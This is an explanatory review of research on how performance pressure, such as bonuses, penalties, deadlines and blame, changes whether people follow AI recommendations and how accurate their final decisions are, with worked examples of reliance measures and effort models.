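# How performance pressure affects AI-assisted decisions by people and AI systems

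## What counts as pressure and how reliance on AI is measured

In AI-assisted decision making, an AI system recommends an answer and a person makes the final decision. Doctors, loan officers and recruiters already work this way, many of them under time limits, for bonuses, or knowing they will have to answer for mistakes. Performance pressure is a common name for these conditions. It includes anything that makes the result of a decision matter more to the person deciding, or makes a good result harder to achieve.

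In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) put 302 online workers under mild pressure as they judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The workers gave an answer, saw an AI system's prediction, and could then change their minds. For some reviews, a correct answer earned a bonus only if it came within 30 seconds, and an on-screen timer counted down. One participant looked for typos and missing punctuation in the untimed reviews, but wrote of the timed ones, "I ended up relying on the AI's decision and just went with it." Half of the AI's predictions were wrong by design, so following them was no more accurate than guessing at random.

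A wrong decision about a hotel review matters little, but one about a scan or a loan application matters much more. We therefore need to know whether pressure generally makes people follow AI advice more or less often, and whether it makes their final decisions better or worse. These are separate questions because following advice less often can lead to better or worse decisions.

### Kinds of pressure

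Pay for right answers is the easiest kind of pressure to study. Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026), in *Incentive-Tuning*, reviewed 97 studies of human-AI decisions that used crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online. Of these, 52 mentioned a bonus. One paid five cents for each correctly labelled review, another paid five dollars to anyone who got more than 65% right, and a third picked one decision at random and paid a dollar if it was correct. These schemes create different pressures even when the sums are similar. A threshold, for example, gives no reason to try harder to someone who is sure to pass or miss it. Kaur and colleagues found that only a few researchers varied the bonus to measure its effect. Most of the studies with bonuses therefore cannot show what the bonus did.

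Loss-framed pay presents the money as something to be lost through errors. The idea comes from prospect theory, a psychological account of choice on which a loss weighs more than a gain of the same size. A clean test would keep the sums fixed and change only the wording, and experiments do not always do this. Haduong and Smith paid 50 cents for each right answer in their baseline condition, and in the "payment pressure" condition they also deducted 80 cents for each wrong one. The gap between a right and a wrong answer thus grew from $0.50 to $1.30. Framing and stakes changed together, and an effect could come from either. (The baseline is not free of pressure either, since it carries a bonus.)

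Time limits make a right answer harder to reach without making it worth more. Their effect depends on whether they cover a single case or the whole task. With a limit of thirty seconds per review, slowness on one review doesn't take time from the others. In *When Thinking Pays Off*, Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026) set a five-minute limit on a task of 30 distorted photographs, so time spent on one photograph left less for the others. Under a shared limit like that, accepting the AI's answer on some cases can be a sensible way to save time for the rest.

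Accountability to others can create pressure even when no money is at stake. Decision-makers who must later justify a decision to a manager, a patient or a court may start to look for the answer that is easiest to defend, which is not always the one most likely to be right. Whether it is easier to defend following the AI system or overriding it depends on the workplace.

Serious harm to third parties, such as defendants or patients, is harder to reproduce in a laboratory, and the person deciding may lose nothing. Haduong and Smith point out that earlier experiments used weighty subjects, such as loan defaults, but the outcomes had little tangible effect on participants. Raees and Papangelis (2026) found in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed tested lay people or crowd workers. Studies in this literature are often called "high-stakes" because of the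 scenario participants read, even though participants have only a few dollars at stake.

At work, these pressures tend to occur together. An emergency doctor has little time, a patient who may die, and a hospital that will review the case. An experiment that varies one pressure can isolate its effect, but the combined effect of several pressures may differ from the sum of their separate effects.

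### Three experimental set-ups

In the most common design, the person answers alone, then sees the AI's advice, and then keeps or revises the answer. Psychologists call this the judge-advisor system and first used it to study advice between people. Raees and Papangelis counted it, or a longer version with more steps, in 20 of their 22 studies. The design records what the person would have done without the AI. But Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) note in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that in many real jobs people see the recommendation from the start, so they make no unaided first decision. They also warn that people may anchor on their first answer, staying close to it because they have already given it. The design is also a problem for studying pressure because it forces people to think before they see the advice, a step they might otherwise skip under a deadline.

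Holstein and colleagues instead had 180 participants choose between accepting the AI's recommendation and solving the case alone. Accepting takes no effort, so even a well-informed person may accept an answer that is less likely to be right than their own would have been. Participants who accepted gave no answer of their own, so the researchers estimated how well people do unaided from the labels that six other people had given each picture. By this measure, a person overrelies on the AI when they accept its recommendation even though their own attempt was more likely to be right.

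The set-up closest to everyday chatbot use lets people consult the chatbot whenever they like. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 359 people seven reasoning puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. 121 people worked alone, and 238 could also consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others. Those with access consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles, and when it gave them a wrong answer, they followed it 79.8% of the time.

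As a measure of overreliance, that last figure mixes people the chatbot misled with people who would have fallen for the tempting answer anyway, since people working alone got only 45.8% of the puzzles right. Comparing accuracy between conditions is safer. On puzzles where the chatbot gave wrong answers, accuracy was 31.5%, about 14 points lower than for people without a chatbot.

Letting people choose whether to consult the AI also separates reliance into two decisions, asking for advice and following it. Pressure may affect only one of them. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants asked for AI advice less often when money was at stake. Researchers could not observe this effect in an experiment that shows the advice automatically.

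### Measuring reliance

Reliance is a behaviour, while trust is an attitude, and a person can have one without the other. For example, someone may distrust a bank adviser and still decide that following the advice is the best option. Overreliance means following AI advice that is wrong, or following it when one's own judgment would have been better. Underreliance means rejecting advice that is right. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. An override is a final decision that differs from the advice.

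When a person's first answer matches the AI's, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or would have kept that answer anyway. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) therefore excludes these cases. It uses the answer-first design and computes two ratios from the disagreements.

> **Relative AI reliance (RAIR)** = cases where the person began wrong, the AI was right, and the person switched to the right answer ÷ all cases where the person began wrong and the AI was right
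>
> **Relative self-reliance (RSR)** = cases where the person began right, the AI was wrong, and the person kept the right answer ÷ all cases where the person began right and the AI was wrong

RAIR and RSR both run from 0 to 1. A low RAIR indicates underreliance on the AI, and a low RSR indicates overreliance. Neither means much alone, since a person who always switches to the AI's answer has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0.

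When a question has only two possible answers, the two ratios add up to 1 for someone who switches equally often whether the advice is good or bad. Only a sum above 1 indicates that the person can tell good advice from bad. In Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment, also on fake hotel reviews, participants who saw only the system's predictions had a RAIR of 0.30 and an RSR of 0.72. These add up to about 1, roughly the result expected if people kept their first answer seven times in ten regardless of whether the advice was right, although the researchers took the high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. When the system also highlighted the words behind its prediction, the ratios were 0.39 and 0.69. Their sum of 1.08 is modest evidence that those participants could tell good advice from bad.

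Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, build this distinction into their definitions. They define the reliance level as the share of disagreements in which the person sides with the AI. They distinguish the loss caused by siding with the AI too often or too rarely from the loss caused by siding with it in the wrong cases. Pressure could cause either loss. A deadline might lead people to accept more advice, or to accept the same amount with less regard for its quality.

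### A worked example

Suppose a person decides 100 cases. Alone, the person is right in 70% of them and the AI in 80%, and their errors are independent. The cases then divide as follows.

| Person's first answer | AI's advice | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 56 |
| Right | Wrong | 14 |
| Wrong | Right | 24 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 6 |

With a RAIR of 0.5, the person fixes 12 of the 24 mistakes the AI could have corrected. With an RSR of 0.5, the person keeps 7 of the 14 right answers the AI disputes. If the person changes nothing where the two agree, the final accuracy is 56 + 12 + 7, or 75%, which is better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone.

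Now suppose pressure makes the person more sceptical, so that RAIR falls to 0.4 and RSR rises to 0.7. Accuracy becomes 56 + 9.6 + 9.8, or 75.4%, a tiny gain. If the AI is instead right in 95% of cases, the person starts out wrong and the AI is right in 28.5 of every 100 cases, while the person starts out right and the AI is wrong in only 3.5. The same shift in behaviour then lowers accuracy from 82.5% to about 80.4%.

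| AI's accuracy | Final accuracy before the shift | Final accuracy after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 65.5% |
| 80% | 75.0% | 75.4% |
| 95% | 82.5% | 80.4% |

The break-even point is an AI accuracy of about 82%. Above that, the change leaves the person in this example worse off, even though they have become slightly better at telling good advice from bad (the ratios now sum to 1.1). Whether a change in reliance is good or bad therefore depends on how accurate the AI is.

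The row for 50% matters because Schemmer and colleagues, and Haduong and Smith, chose their cases so that half of the advice was wrong. When advice is wrong that often, scepticism is almost bound to improve accuracy. Pressure that raises accuracy in such an experiment by making people more sceptical would not necessarily help in a clinic whose AI is right 95% of the time.

The example also shows that whether a person overrelies on AI depends on the definition. With the AI that is right in 80 of 100 cases, the person's final decisions before the shift match its advice in 81. Schoeffer and colleagues suggest that people may be said to overrely when they accept more advice than the AI gets right, so this person overrelies slightly. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists that test and another, on which reliance is excessive if people accept wrong suggestions more often than right ones.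 This person accepts 65% of the wrong ones and 85% of the right ones, and so does not overrely on the second test. Guo and colleagues compare the person with an ideal decision-maker. If nothing in the cases indicates who is right, the ideal decision-maker sides with the AI in all 38 disagreements, because the AI is right in 24 of them. The person sides with it in only 19 and so underrelies.

Published rates of overreliance differ for the same reason. Ten of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed count every final decision that matches wrong advice as overreliance, even if the person had made the same mistake before seeing the advice. In the example, this method gives a rate of 13 out of 20, or 65%. The RSR method gives 7 out of 14, or 50%, for the same decisions.

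### People as the safeguard

This matters most where a person is there to catch the AI's errors. Researchers and policymakers have often recommended human oversight in lending, hiring and healthcare, and some laws require it. Oversight works only if the person overrides wrong advice, which people often fail to do. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants corrected wrong AI advice in 40.0% of cases when it came without explanations and in 37.7% when it came with them.

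Pressure that makes the overseer more sceptical does not always improve oversight. The AI that is right in 95% of cases makes five errors in 100, and the person begins with the right answer in 3.5 of those. The shift towards scepticism raises the number of errors caught from 1.75 to 2.45, but it also raises the number of times the person wrongly rejects good advice from 14.25 to 17.1. That is about four more wrongful overrides for each extra error caught. An employer who counted only the errors caught would call the pressure a success, and could be right if an uncaught error means a missed tumour and a wrongful override means an unnecessary second scan. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the pressure has made oversight worse.

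## What theories of effort and choking predict

Accepting an AI system's answer is quicker and easier than working one out. In a simple theory of reliance, people weigh the extra effort of thinking for themselves against the value of a right answer, and pressure changes either the effort or the value. Research on choking adds the possibility that higher stakes make people think less well. Blame complicates both accounts, because a person who errs may face different consequences for following the AI than for overruling it.

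### When accepting the advice is worth it

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, modelled a person who sees an AI's answer and either accepts it or solves the case alone. Holstein and colleagues used a slightly more general version, in which the person gains γ (gamma) for a right answer and loses β (beta) for a wrong one. A person who solves the case alone also loses λ (lambda) in time and mental effort, whether or not the answer is right. Accepting the AI's answer carries no such loss. P_AI is the probability that the AI is right, and P_H is the probability that the person would be right alone.

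On average, accepting is worth P_AI × γ − (1 − P_AI) × β, which simplifies to P_AI × (γ + β) − β. Solving alone is worth P_H × (γ + β) − β − λ. The person should accept when the first amount is at least as large as the second. Cancelling −β and dividing by γ + β gives the rule:

> **Accept the AI's answer when P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β)**

The sum γ + β is the stakes, the gap between the payoff for a right answer and the payoff for a wrong one.

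Suppose a person working alone is right 80% of the time, earns 20 cents for a right answer and loses 10 cents for a wrong one, so the stakes are 30 cents. If the effort of solving a case feels as bad as losing 6 cents, λ/(γ + β) is 0.20, and the person accepts any AI that is at least 60% accurate. Accepting the answers of an AI that is right 70% of the time earns 11 cents on average. Solving alone earns 14 cents on average, but is worth only 8 after subtracting 6 for effort. The person therefore accepts an AI they know is less accurate than they are. This is overreliance, and Holstein and colleagues point out that it arises "even under perfect information."

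Quadrupling the pay and the penalty raises the stakes to $1.20. The same 6 cents of effort then lowers the threshold by only 5 percentage points, to 75%. The person rejects the AI, which is 70% accurate, and solves the case alone, so accuracy rises from 70% to 80%.

In this example, higher pay changes behaviour only if the AI's accuracy is between 60% and 75%. At either level of pay, the person accepts an AI that is right 95% of the time and ignores one that is right half the time. An experiment with an AI outside that range could find no effect of pay even if the model were correct.

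The threshold is also the same whether the money comes as a reward or a penalty, because only the total matters. Framing pay as a loss has a separate effect only if people weigh losses more heavily than gains, as prospect theory holds. If a lost cent weighs twice as much as a gained one, the 10-cent penalty counts as 20 cents, and the threshold at the lower level of pay rises from 60% to 65%.

### What a deadline does to the threshold

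A deadline shared by all the cases acts like a higher λ, because time spent on one case leaves less for the rest. Holstein and colleagues name medical diagnosis, legal review and content moderation as jobs where large caseloads keep the cost of effort high.

Higher pay only partly offsets this cost, because it also makes the lost time more valuable. Suppose that in the time it takes to solve one case, the person could have accepted the 70% AI's answer on half of another. At the lower stakes that time is worth 5.5 cents, which raises λ to 11.5 cents and lowers the threshold from 60% to about 42%. At the higher stakes it is worth 22 cents, and the threshold is about 57%. So even with four times the pay, a person under this deadline accepts worse advice than a person on the original pay with no deadline.

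If a limit on each case, such as thirty seconds, is too short for a person to think properly, it mainly lowers P_H. It does not raise λ as a shared deadline does. A person whose own accuracy falls to 60% under the limit is right to accept advice from the AI, which is 70% accurate. People may therefore follow AI advice more often under both kinds of deadline, but for reasons that call for different remedies. Under a shared deadline they may be accepting advice when they could give a better answer themselves, whereas a limit per case may leave them without a better answer.

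### Checking the answer instead of redoing the work

People can also check the AI's answer without solving the whole case. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) include this option in a broader cost-benefit account in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argue that overreliance is a strategic choice rather than an unavoidable flaw in human thinking, but allow that people may weigh the costs and benefits unconsciously.

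The numbers above illustrate their point. If a check takes effort worth 2 cents and always reveals whether the AI's answer is right, the person can keep the right answers and solve the remaining cases alone. With the 70% AI at the lower stakes, this is worth about 14 cents a case, compared with 11 for accepting every answer and 8 for solving every case alone, and accuracy reaches 94%. If the check takes 6 cents of effort, as much as the task itself, checking is worth only about 10 cents a case, so the person goes back to accepting answers without checking. At the higher stakes, even the 6-cent check is worthwhile.

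Explanations of an AI's answer have often failed to reduce overreliance, perhaps because checking them takes too much effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues note that reading an AI's explanation of its answer to a reading-comprehension question takes about as much effort as answering the question. In their experiments, people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. Explanations made no difference to overreliance when the mazes were easy but reduced it when the mazes were hard, and explanations that were easier to follow reduced it more. Higher pay for correct answers also reduced overreliance.

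### What the effort model takes for granted

Bansal and colleagues explicitly assume that the person is equally accurate on every case, chooses the option with the highest expected value, and trusts the AI's stated confidence as a true measure of how often it is right.

Equal accuracy on every case is the easiest of these assumptions to drop, because the person can apply the rule to each case separately. People seem to distinguish between cases to some extent. In the ordinary-pay condition of Holstein and colleagues' experiment, where the screen showed how confident the AI was, participants accepted 73% of its answers on photographs that it classified better than people do, and 22% on photographs that people classify better.

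Much more depends on whether people know the two accuracies. If an AI reports 90% confidence but is right only 60% of the time, a person who believes the report accepts the answer at any level of pay. Raising the stakes then helps only if it leads the person to question the report.

Higher pay can even lead to worse decisions when people misjudge their own ability. In the model, a fully informed person never underrelies, because they always accept an AI that is at least as good as they are. Now suppose that the person who is right 80% of the time believes the figure is 90%. Their threshold for accepting an AI is 70% at the lower stakes and 85% at the higher ones. If the AI is right 83% of the time, they accept it at the lower stakes because it saves them effort, even though they think they are more accurate. At the higher stakes they reject it, and their accuracy falls from 83% to 80%.

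Another assumption of the model is that more effort improves accuracy. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, tested this on 1,236 university students in Nairobi, who worked without AI. The students answered questions that people often get wrong in predictable ways. For example, they estimated how likely a woman with a positive mammogram is to have breast cancer, given how rare the disease is and how often the test is wrong. The correct answer was about 8%, and most people guess far too high. Everyone first answered some questions for no bonus, then others for a bonus of either 130 shillings, about $1.30, or 13,000 shillings, which was more than the median student's monthly income.

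The large bonus made students spend about 40% longer on each question, but accuracy barely changed. It improved significantly on only one of six kinds of task, short puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, where a second look is often enough to catch the mistake. Even with the large bonus, error rates ranged from 40% to 90% across the tasks. Experimental economists and Harvard students who forecast the results had expected the larger bonus to produce an improvement of about 25%.

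Higher pay can get people to use the skills they have, but they won't gain missing skills from it during the task. For example, someone who doesn't know how to combine a disease's rarity with a test's error rate gains little from spending another minute on the problem. If people also lack the skills needed to detect fake reviews or read scans, higher pay will make them slower without making them better at catching the AI's errors.

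One of Enke and colleagues' tasks is a particular problem for the view that overreliance is a choice. Students saw an arbitrary number, derived from their phone number and year of birth, before they estimated a quantity such as how many minutes sunlight takes to reach Jupiter. Their estimates were biased towards this number, and the large bonus did not significantly improve them. An AI's answer is far more informative than an arbitrary number, but if seeing it biases people's judgment in the same way, some overreliance will persist however much they are paid.

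### Choking

In the effort model, more pay never makes a well-informed person less accurate. Psychologists who study choking argue that it can and have proposed several mechanisms.

According to the distraction account, worries about the result take up working memory, the limited capacity people use to hold and combine information while they think. This should do the most harm in tasks like mental arithmetic. The self-monitoring account, usually called explicit monitoring, concerns skills practised until they need little attention. According to the review *Choking under pressure* (2015), beginners follow rules step by step, but experts no longer have to. Under pressure, experts start watching their own steps again and become slow and erratic, like beginners.

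The two accounts seem to contradict each other, since one blames too little attention to the task and the other too much. *Pressure in the spotlight* (2026) describes a way to reconcile them by separating outcome pressure, such as a prize, from monitoring pressure, such as an audience. A prize would mainly distract people, while an audience would mainly make them watch themselves.

Neither account was developed for people who receive advice, so any prediction about reliance on AI is an inference. Comparing an AI's answer with the evidence takes working memory, so a distracted person should be worse at it. A radiologist who recognises most tumours at a glance may be more impaired by being watched.

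The effect of choking on reliance would depend largely on whether people notice it. In the earlier example, a person who is normally right 80% of the time faces the higher stakes with an AI that is right 70% of the time. If choking lowers the person's accuracy to 65% and they notice, their threshold falls to 60%, so they accept the AI's answers and are right 70% of the time. If they don't notice, they keep working alone and are right only 65% of the time, which means pressure has produced underreliance.

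### Arousal and the inverted U

Another explanation of choking, described in the review *Under pressure* (2023), is over-arousal. On this account, a large reward creates an urge to respond quickly, which helps on simple tasks but causes errors on complex or unfamiliar ones. The idea comes from experiments that the psychologists Robert Yerkes and John Dodson published in 1908, in which animals learned to avoid electric shocks. Textbooks often summarise the result as an inverted U, with performance best at a middle level of arousal and worse when arousal is lower or higher.

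The textbook curve relating arousal to performance is too simple. *A review of music performance anxiety in the lens of stress models* (2025) notes that Yerkes and Dodson found that high arousal harmed performance only on difficult tasks, and that writers in the 1950s dropped this condition. *A Multiple-Well Framework for Human Perceptual Decision-Making* (2026) still describes broad agreement that people perform best at intermediate arousal, though the exact shape of the curve remains in dispute.

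Recent tests give the idea mixed support. In *Mapping the dose–response relationship between monetary reward and cognitive performance* (2023), 254 people switched between tasks for no reward, a medium reward or an extreme one. Larger rewards generally improved performance, and the inverted U appeared only when the experimenters put the cash on the table in front of the participants. In *Daily arousal variation has little effect on sustained attention performance* (2023), how sleepy people felt had little effect on how they did on an attention test, though ordinary sleepiness is very different from the agitation of a high-stakes decision.

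A more basic weakness is that the curve can't predict whether pressure will improve or worsen people's use of AI unless the peak for the given task is already known. Otherwise, either result would fit the curve.

### The experiments on very large rewards

*Large Stakes and Big Mistakes* (Ariely, Gneezy and colleagues, 2009) provides the best-known evidence that large rewards can worsen performance. In the study, 87 residents of a rural town in India played six games that required memory, dexterity or ingenuity. Depending on the group, a very good performance earned 4, 40 or 400 rupees per game, and a good one earned half that. The largest prize was close to what an average person in rural India spent in a month.

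Players in the 4-rupee group earned 35.4% of the money available to them, compared with 36.7% in the 40-rupee group and 19.5% in the 400-rupee group. In one game, players had to fit nine metal quarter-circles into a frame. A quarter of the 4-rupee group and a third of the 40-rupee group did it fast enough to win the full prize, but nobody in the 400-rupee group did.

Ariely and colleagues then tested 24 students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on two tasks, for up to $30 or up to $300 each. The students did better for the larger sum when they had to press two keys in alternation as fast as possible, but worse when they had to find the two numbers in a grid that added up to 10. In a third experiment, at the University of Chicago, students unscrambled words for the same pay either in private or in front of the group. They solved an average of 1.16 out of three in private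 and 0.67 in front of the group.

In *The roles of selection and practice in mitigating negative responses*, Macera (2025) repeated the number-finding task with a much larger sample of students in Chile, again with one reward ten times the other. Among 144 students who came without knowing what the task was, performance was 6% lower for the large reward, a difference that could be due to chance. Students who had volunteered for a study of mathematical skills did 12% better for the large reward, and students who could first practise for up to 20 minutes did 9% better. Doctors and loan officers have chosen their work and practised it for years, so they probably respond to high rewards more like the volunteers and the practised students.

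Other attempts to produce choking have failed. In *Investigating Choking Under Pressure in Novice Participants Across Digital and Live Platforms*, Katsumata (2023) offered participants money and pretended to record their performance, a combination that had produced choking in earlier experiments. Participants did arithmetic online or putted golf balls in a laboratory. Neither group choked, and the putting group improved. Participants also did not report the expected rise in pressure, so the study is weak evidence about people who do feel pressure.

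*Performance Under Pressure*, a doctoral dissertation from the University of California, Irvine, pooled the results of many pressure experiments. Pressure harmed performance in some and improved it in others, and none of the explanations that researchers had proposed could predict which would happen. *Monkeys exhibit a paradoxical decrease in performance in high-stakes scenarios* (2021) reports choking in a reaching task, so it is not limited to people. But the students in Nairobi did no worse with more than a month's income at stake, and answering questions, as they did, is closer to judging AI advice than throwing balls at a target is.

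### Blame for following and for overriding

People can suffer more from an error if they made it against advice. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) builds a formal theory around this effect. Its main example is a judge who receives an algorithm's recommendation on whether to release or jail a defendant before trial. If the judge releases someone whom the algorithm recommended jailing, and that person commits a crime, the judge suffers more than if the algorithm had also favoured release. The cause may be an audit or a public backlash. It may also be psychological, if the judge treats the recommendation as a reference point and feels a bad result as a loss against it.

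Suppose that wrongly jailing a defendant counts as a harm of 1 and wrongly releasing one as a harm of 4. The judge should then release anyone whose risk of offending or failing to appear is 20% or less (1 ÷ (1 + 4)). If blame for defying a recommendation to jail adds 5 to the harm the judge counts for a wrongful release, the limit falls to 10% (1 ÷ (1 + 4 + 5)). The judge then jails a defendant with a 15% risk, despite having private information that favours release and still thinking release is right after taking the algorithm's information into account.

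Because the problem arises from defying a recommendation, McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that the algorithm should sometimes make none. In borderline cases, it could report that the risk is uncertain or withhold its risk score. The judge would lose some information but could decide without fear of overriding a recommendation.

People can also be blamed for following the advice, for example if a hospital expects its doctors to catch the AI's mistakes. The effort model can include both kinds of blame. At the higher stakes, the person who is right 80% of the time has a threshold of 75%. An extra penalty of 60 cents for errors made when working alone lowers the threshold to 65%. The same penalty for errors made by accepting the AI's answer raises it to about 83%, so the person rejects some advice that is better than their own judgment. Effort matters less as the stakes rise, but blame may not.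 An employer who punishes grave errors severely may also punish an unsuccessful override severely, and then higher stakes would not make people more willing to override.

The table sets out what each theory leads one to expect when pressure increases. The entries for choking are the most speculative.

| Theory and source of pressure | Time spent per case | Overreliance | Underreliance | Accuracy |
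|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort, higher stakes | More | Less | No change, or more if people are overconfident | Higher if effort helps |
| Effort, shared deadline | Less | More | No change or less | Lower if the person is better than the AI |
| Choking through distraction | Unclear | More if people check the AI less well | More if people do not notice they are choking | Lower on tasks that strain working memory |
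| Choking through self-monitoring | More | Unclear | More if people do not notice they are choking | Lower for practised skills |
| Choking through over-arousal | Less | More if people rush | Unclear | Lower on difficult tasks |
| Blame for overriding | Less | More | Less | Lower if the person is better than the AI |
| Blame for following | More | Less | More | Lower if the AI is better than the person |

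## Pay experiments in which the advice beats the person

In some kinds of work, the advice is better than the judgment of almost anyone who receives it. *The effects of financial incentives in experiments* (Camerer and Hogarth, 1999) cites a review of nearly a hundred field studies in which experts in law, medicine, psychiatry and graduate admissions made worse predictions than simple formulas. People usually do best to follow such advice, so the danger is that they rely on it too little.

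Pay could increase this danger, because in the effort model higher stakes can lead people who overrate themselves to reject advice they would otherwise have taken. Two experiments from before modern AI seemed to show pay having this effect, but a much larger recent experiment found the opposite.

### Abandoning a good rule for ten cents

In 1986, Hal Arkes, Robyn Dawes and Caryn Christensen gave people the grades of 20 students and asked them to predict which had won honours. They also gave some participants a simple formula, told them it was right 70% of the time, and warned them that it was hard to beat. According to Camerer and Hogarth, unpaid participants generally used the formula and got 66% of their predictions right, while those who could earn ten cents a prediction tended to abandon it and got 63% right.

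These figures roughly indicate how often people overrode the formula. When there are only two possible answers, overriding a correct prediction produces an error, and overriding a wrong one corrects it. Overriding therefore raises accuracy only if the person can pick out cases where the formula is more likely to be wrong than right. If people override at random in a share d of cases, their accuracy is 0.70 × (1 − d) + 0.30 × d, or 0.70 − 0.40d. Under that assumption, an accuracy of 66% means overriding the formula for two students in 20, and 63% means overriding it for three or four.

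The result is paradoxical because money should make people want to be right, and following the formula was an easy way to be right more often. Camerer and Hogarth argue that paid people tried harder by adding their own judgment to the formula or ignoring it, which made their predictions worse. But the experiment did not measure effort directly, so this is an inference from how people used the formula.

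Robert Ashton's 1990 experiment on predicting bond ratings, which grade how likely a borrower is to repay, had the same result. The paper's subtitle refers to "paradoxical effects of incentives, feedback, and justification", so the paradox extended beyond money. Auditors can be reluctant to use decision aids even without extra pressure. In 1991, Ashton reported that only 2 of 91 auditors consistently used an equation that combined three financial ratios to predict bond ratings.

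A difference of three percentage points is weak evidence for a general rule. Camerer and Hogarth reviewed 74 studies of pay and found that it most often had no effect on average performance. They expected many of the studies in which pay hurt performance to be controversial, and suggested that researchers start by trying to replicate them.

Their review also includes older experiments in which pay made people follow a simple rule more closely. Participants bet repeatedly on which of two lights would come on. If the red light comes on 60% of the time, always betting on red wins 60% of the bets. But people often bet on red only about 60% of the time, which wins about 52%. Higher pay moved them towards always betting on red. Camerer and Hogarth suggest that people vary their bets because the task is boring, and that money makes them put up with the boredom.

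### Estimating the price of apartments

In *Incentives, Framing, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues (2026) studied 1,489 people who estimated the nightly prices of ten Airbnb apartments in Vienna from each apartment's photo, description, review scores and location. About a third worked without advice. The others made a first estimate, saw an algorithm's estimate, and then gave a final one. Participants received a fixed payment, pay based on their own accuracy, or tournament pay based on how they did compared with others.

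The researchers measured reliance as the weight of advice, the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the person moves:

> **Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)**

Someone who first guesses €60, sees advice of €110 and settles on €85 has a weight of advice of 0.5, or 50%.

In this task, the best weight on the algorithm's advice was close to 100%. When Greiner and colleagues predicted the true price from the algorithm's estimate and the person's first estimate, the algorithm's counted about 16 times as much. People's first estimates therefore added almost no useful information to the algorithm's.

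Both kinds of performance-based pay increased reliance on the advice. Over all ten apartments, individual performance pay raised the weight of advice by about 10 percentage points, and tournament pay by about 7. The table shows the differences from fixed pay for participants who received advice described simply as coming from an AI algorithm. Asterisks mark differences that are not statistically significant at the 5% level.

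| Apartments | Weight of advice, individual pay | Weight of advice, tournament pay | Time per apartment, individual pay | Time per apartment, tournament pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | +14 points | +5 points* | +24 seconds | +20 seconds |
| Second to fifth | +9 points | +6 points | +8 seconds | +5 seconds* |
| Sixth to tenth | +9 points | +7 points | +4 seconds* | +4 seconds* |

The extra time shrank as people got used to the task, but their extra reliance on the advice lasted. People spent nearly all of the extra time on the first estimate, before they saw the advice. Pay added less than a second to the time spent on the final estimate, a difference that could be due to chance.

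Despite the extra work, pay did not make the first estimates of people with AI advice significantly more accurate. It did not significantly reduce the error of their final estimates either, even though they gave more weight to advice that was better than their own guesses. *Incentives, Framing, and Trust in AI*, an early summary of the study by Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues, reported that pay improved performance both with and without advice, but the published analysis does not support this claim for people with advice.

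Greiner and colleagues suspect that large differences between individuals hid a small benefit. They recalculated the final estimates as if everyone in a group had given the advice that group's average weight. In this recalculation, individual pay reduced error, but tournament pay still had no significant effect.

Advice improved accuracy far more than performance-based pay did. From the second to the fifth apartment, tournament pay made people without advice more accurate, but only by about a third as much as AI advice did for people on fixed pay. Tournament pay made almost no difference to the accuracy of people who had AI advice.

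In the Vienna experiment, people competing in a tournament moved closer to the algorithm's estimates than people on fixed pay. One might have expected tournament pay to reduce reliance, because competitors who all follow the same algorithm give the same answers and nobody pulls ahead. Someone who wants to win therefore has a reason to gamble on a different estimate. Camerer and Hogarth noted that tournaments should in theory encourage such risk-taking, but that few researchers had tested whether they do.

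The description of the algorithm affected the weight of advice too. Some participants read that the algorithm's advice also drew on five experts on the Viennese property market. For people on fixed pay, this raised the weight of advice by about 7 points, and by 9 points on the first apartment. Under individual performance pay, it had no positive effect on the first apartment. Performance pay and a reassuring description may therefore partly substitute for each other. In a follow-up survey, 1,516 students each read one of six accounts of how the experts and the algorithm worked together. They rated the credibility of the advice at around 6 out of 10, whichever account they read.

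### Higher stakes with little extra money

*Enhancing Human-AI Collaboration* (Introzzi, 2025), a doctoral thesis at the University of Milano-Bicocca, varied the stakes from one decision to the next. In the first experiment, 44 people judged which way a cloud of dots was moving. An answer counted as right if it was within 10 degrees of the true direction. Participants then saw an artificial adviser's judgment and gave a final answer. One adviser was as accurate as the participant, and the other was about 20 percentage points more accurate. Participants knew their own accuracy and the adviser's, and they learned the true direction after every decision.

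In high-stakes decisions, a right answer was worth €20 and a wrong one cost €10. In low-stakes decisions, the amounts were €1 and 50 cents. Participants saw the stakes only after their first answer, so the stakes could affect how they used the advice but not their first answer.

The stakes made almost no difference to how much people used the advice or how accurate they were. People moved 41.2% of the way towards the advice when the stakes were low and 41.6% when they were high. Their final accuracy was 50.0% with low stakes and 49.6% with high stakes. The quality of the adviser mattered much more. People moved 48.5% of the way towards the more accurate adviser and 34.7% towards the less accurate one. Introzzi also ran an experiment in which the stakes stayed the same for a whole block of decisions. Introzzi concludes that higher stakes tended to make people slower without noticeably improving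 their final judgments.

This experiment is weaker evidence about large rewards than the €20 prize suggests. Introzzi paid participants the average result of their high-stakes decisions plus the average result of their low-stakes ones. With about 60 high-stakes decisions, getting one right instead of wrong added about 50 cents to a person's pay, compared with about two cents for a low-stakes decision. The experiment therefore shows how people respond when the screen displays a large reward but their actual pay changes by a modest amount.

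### Why the results differ

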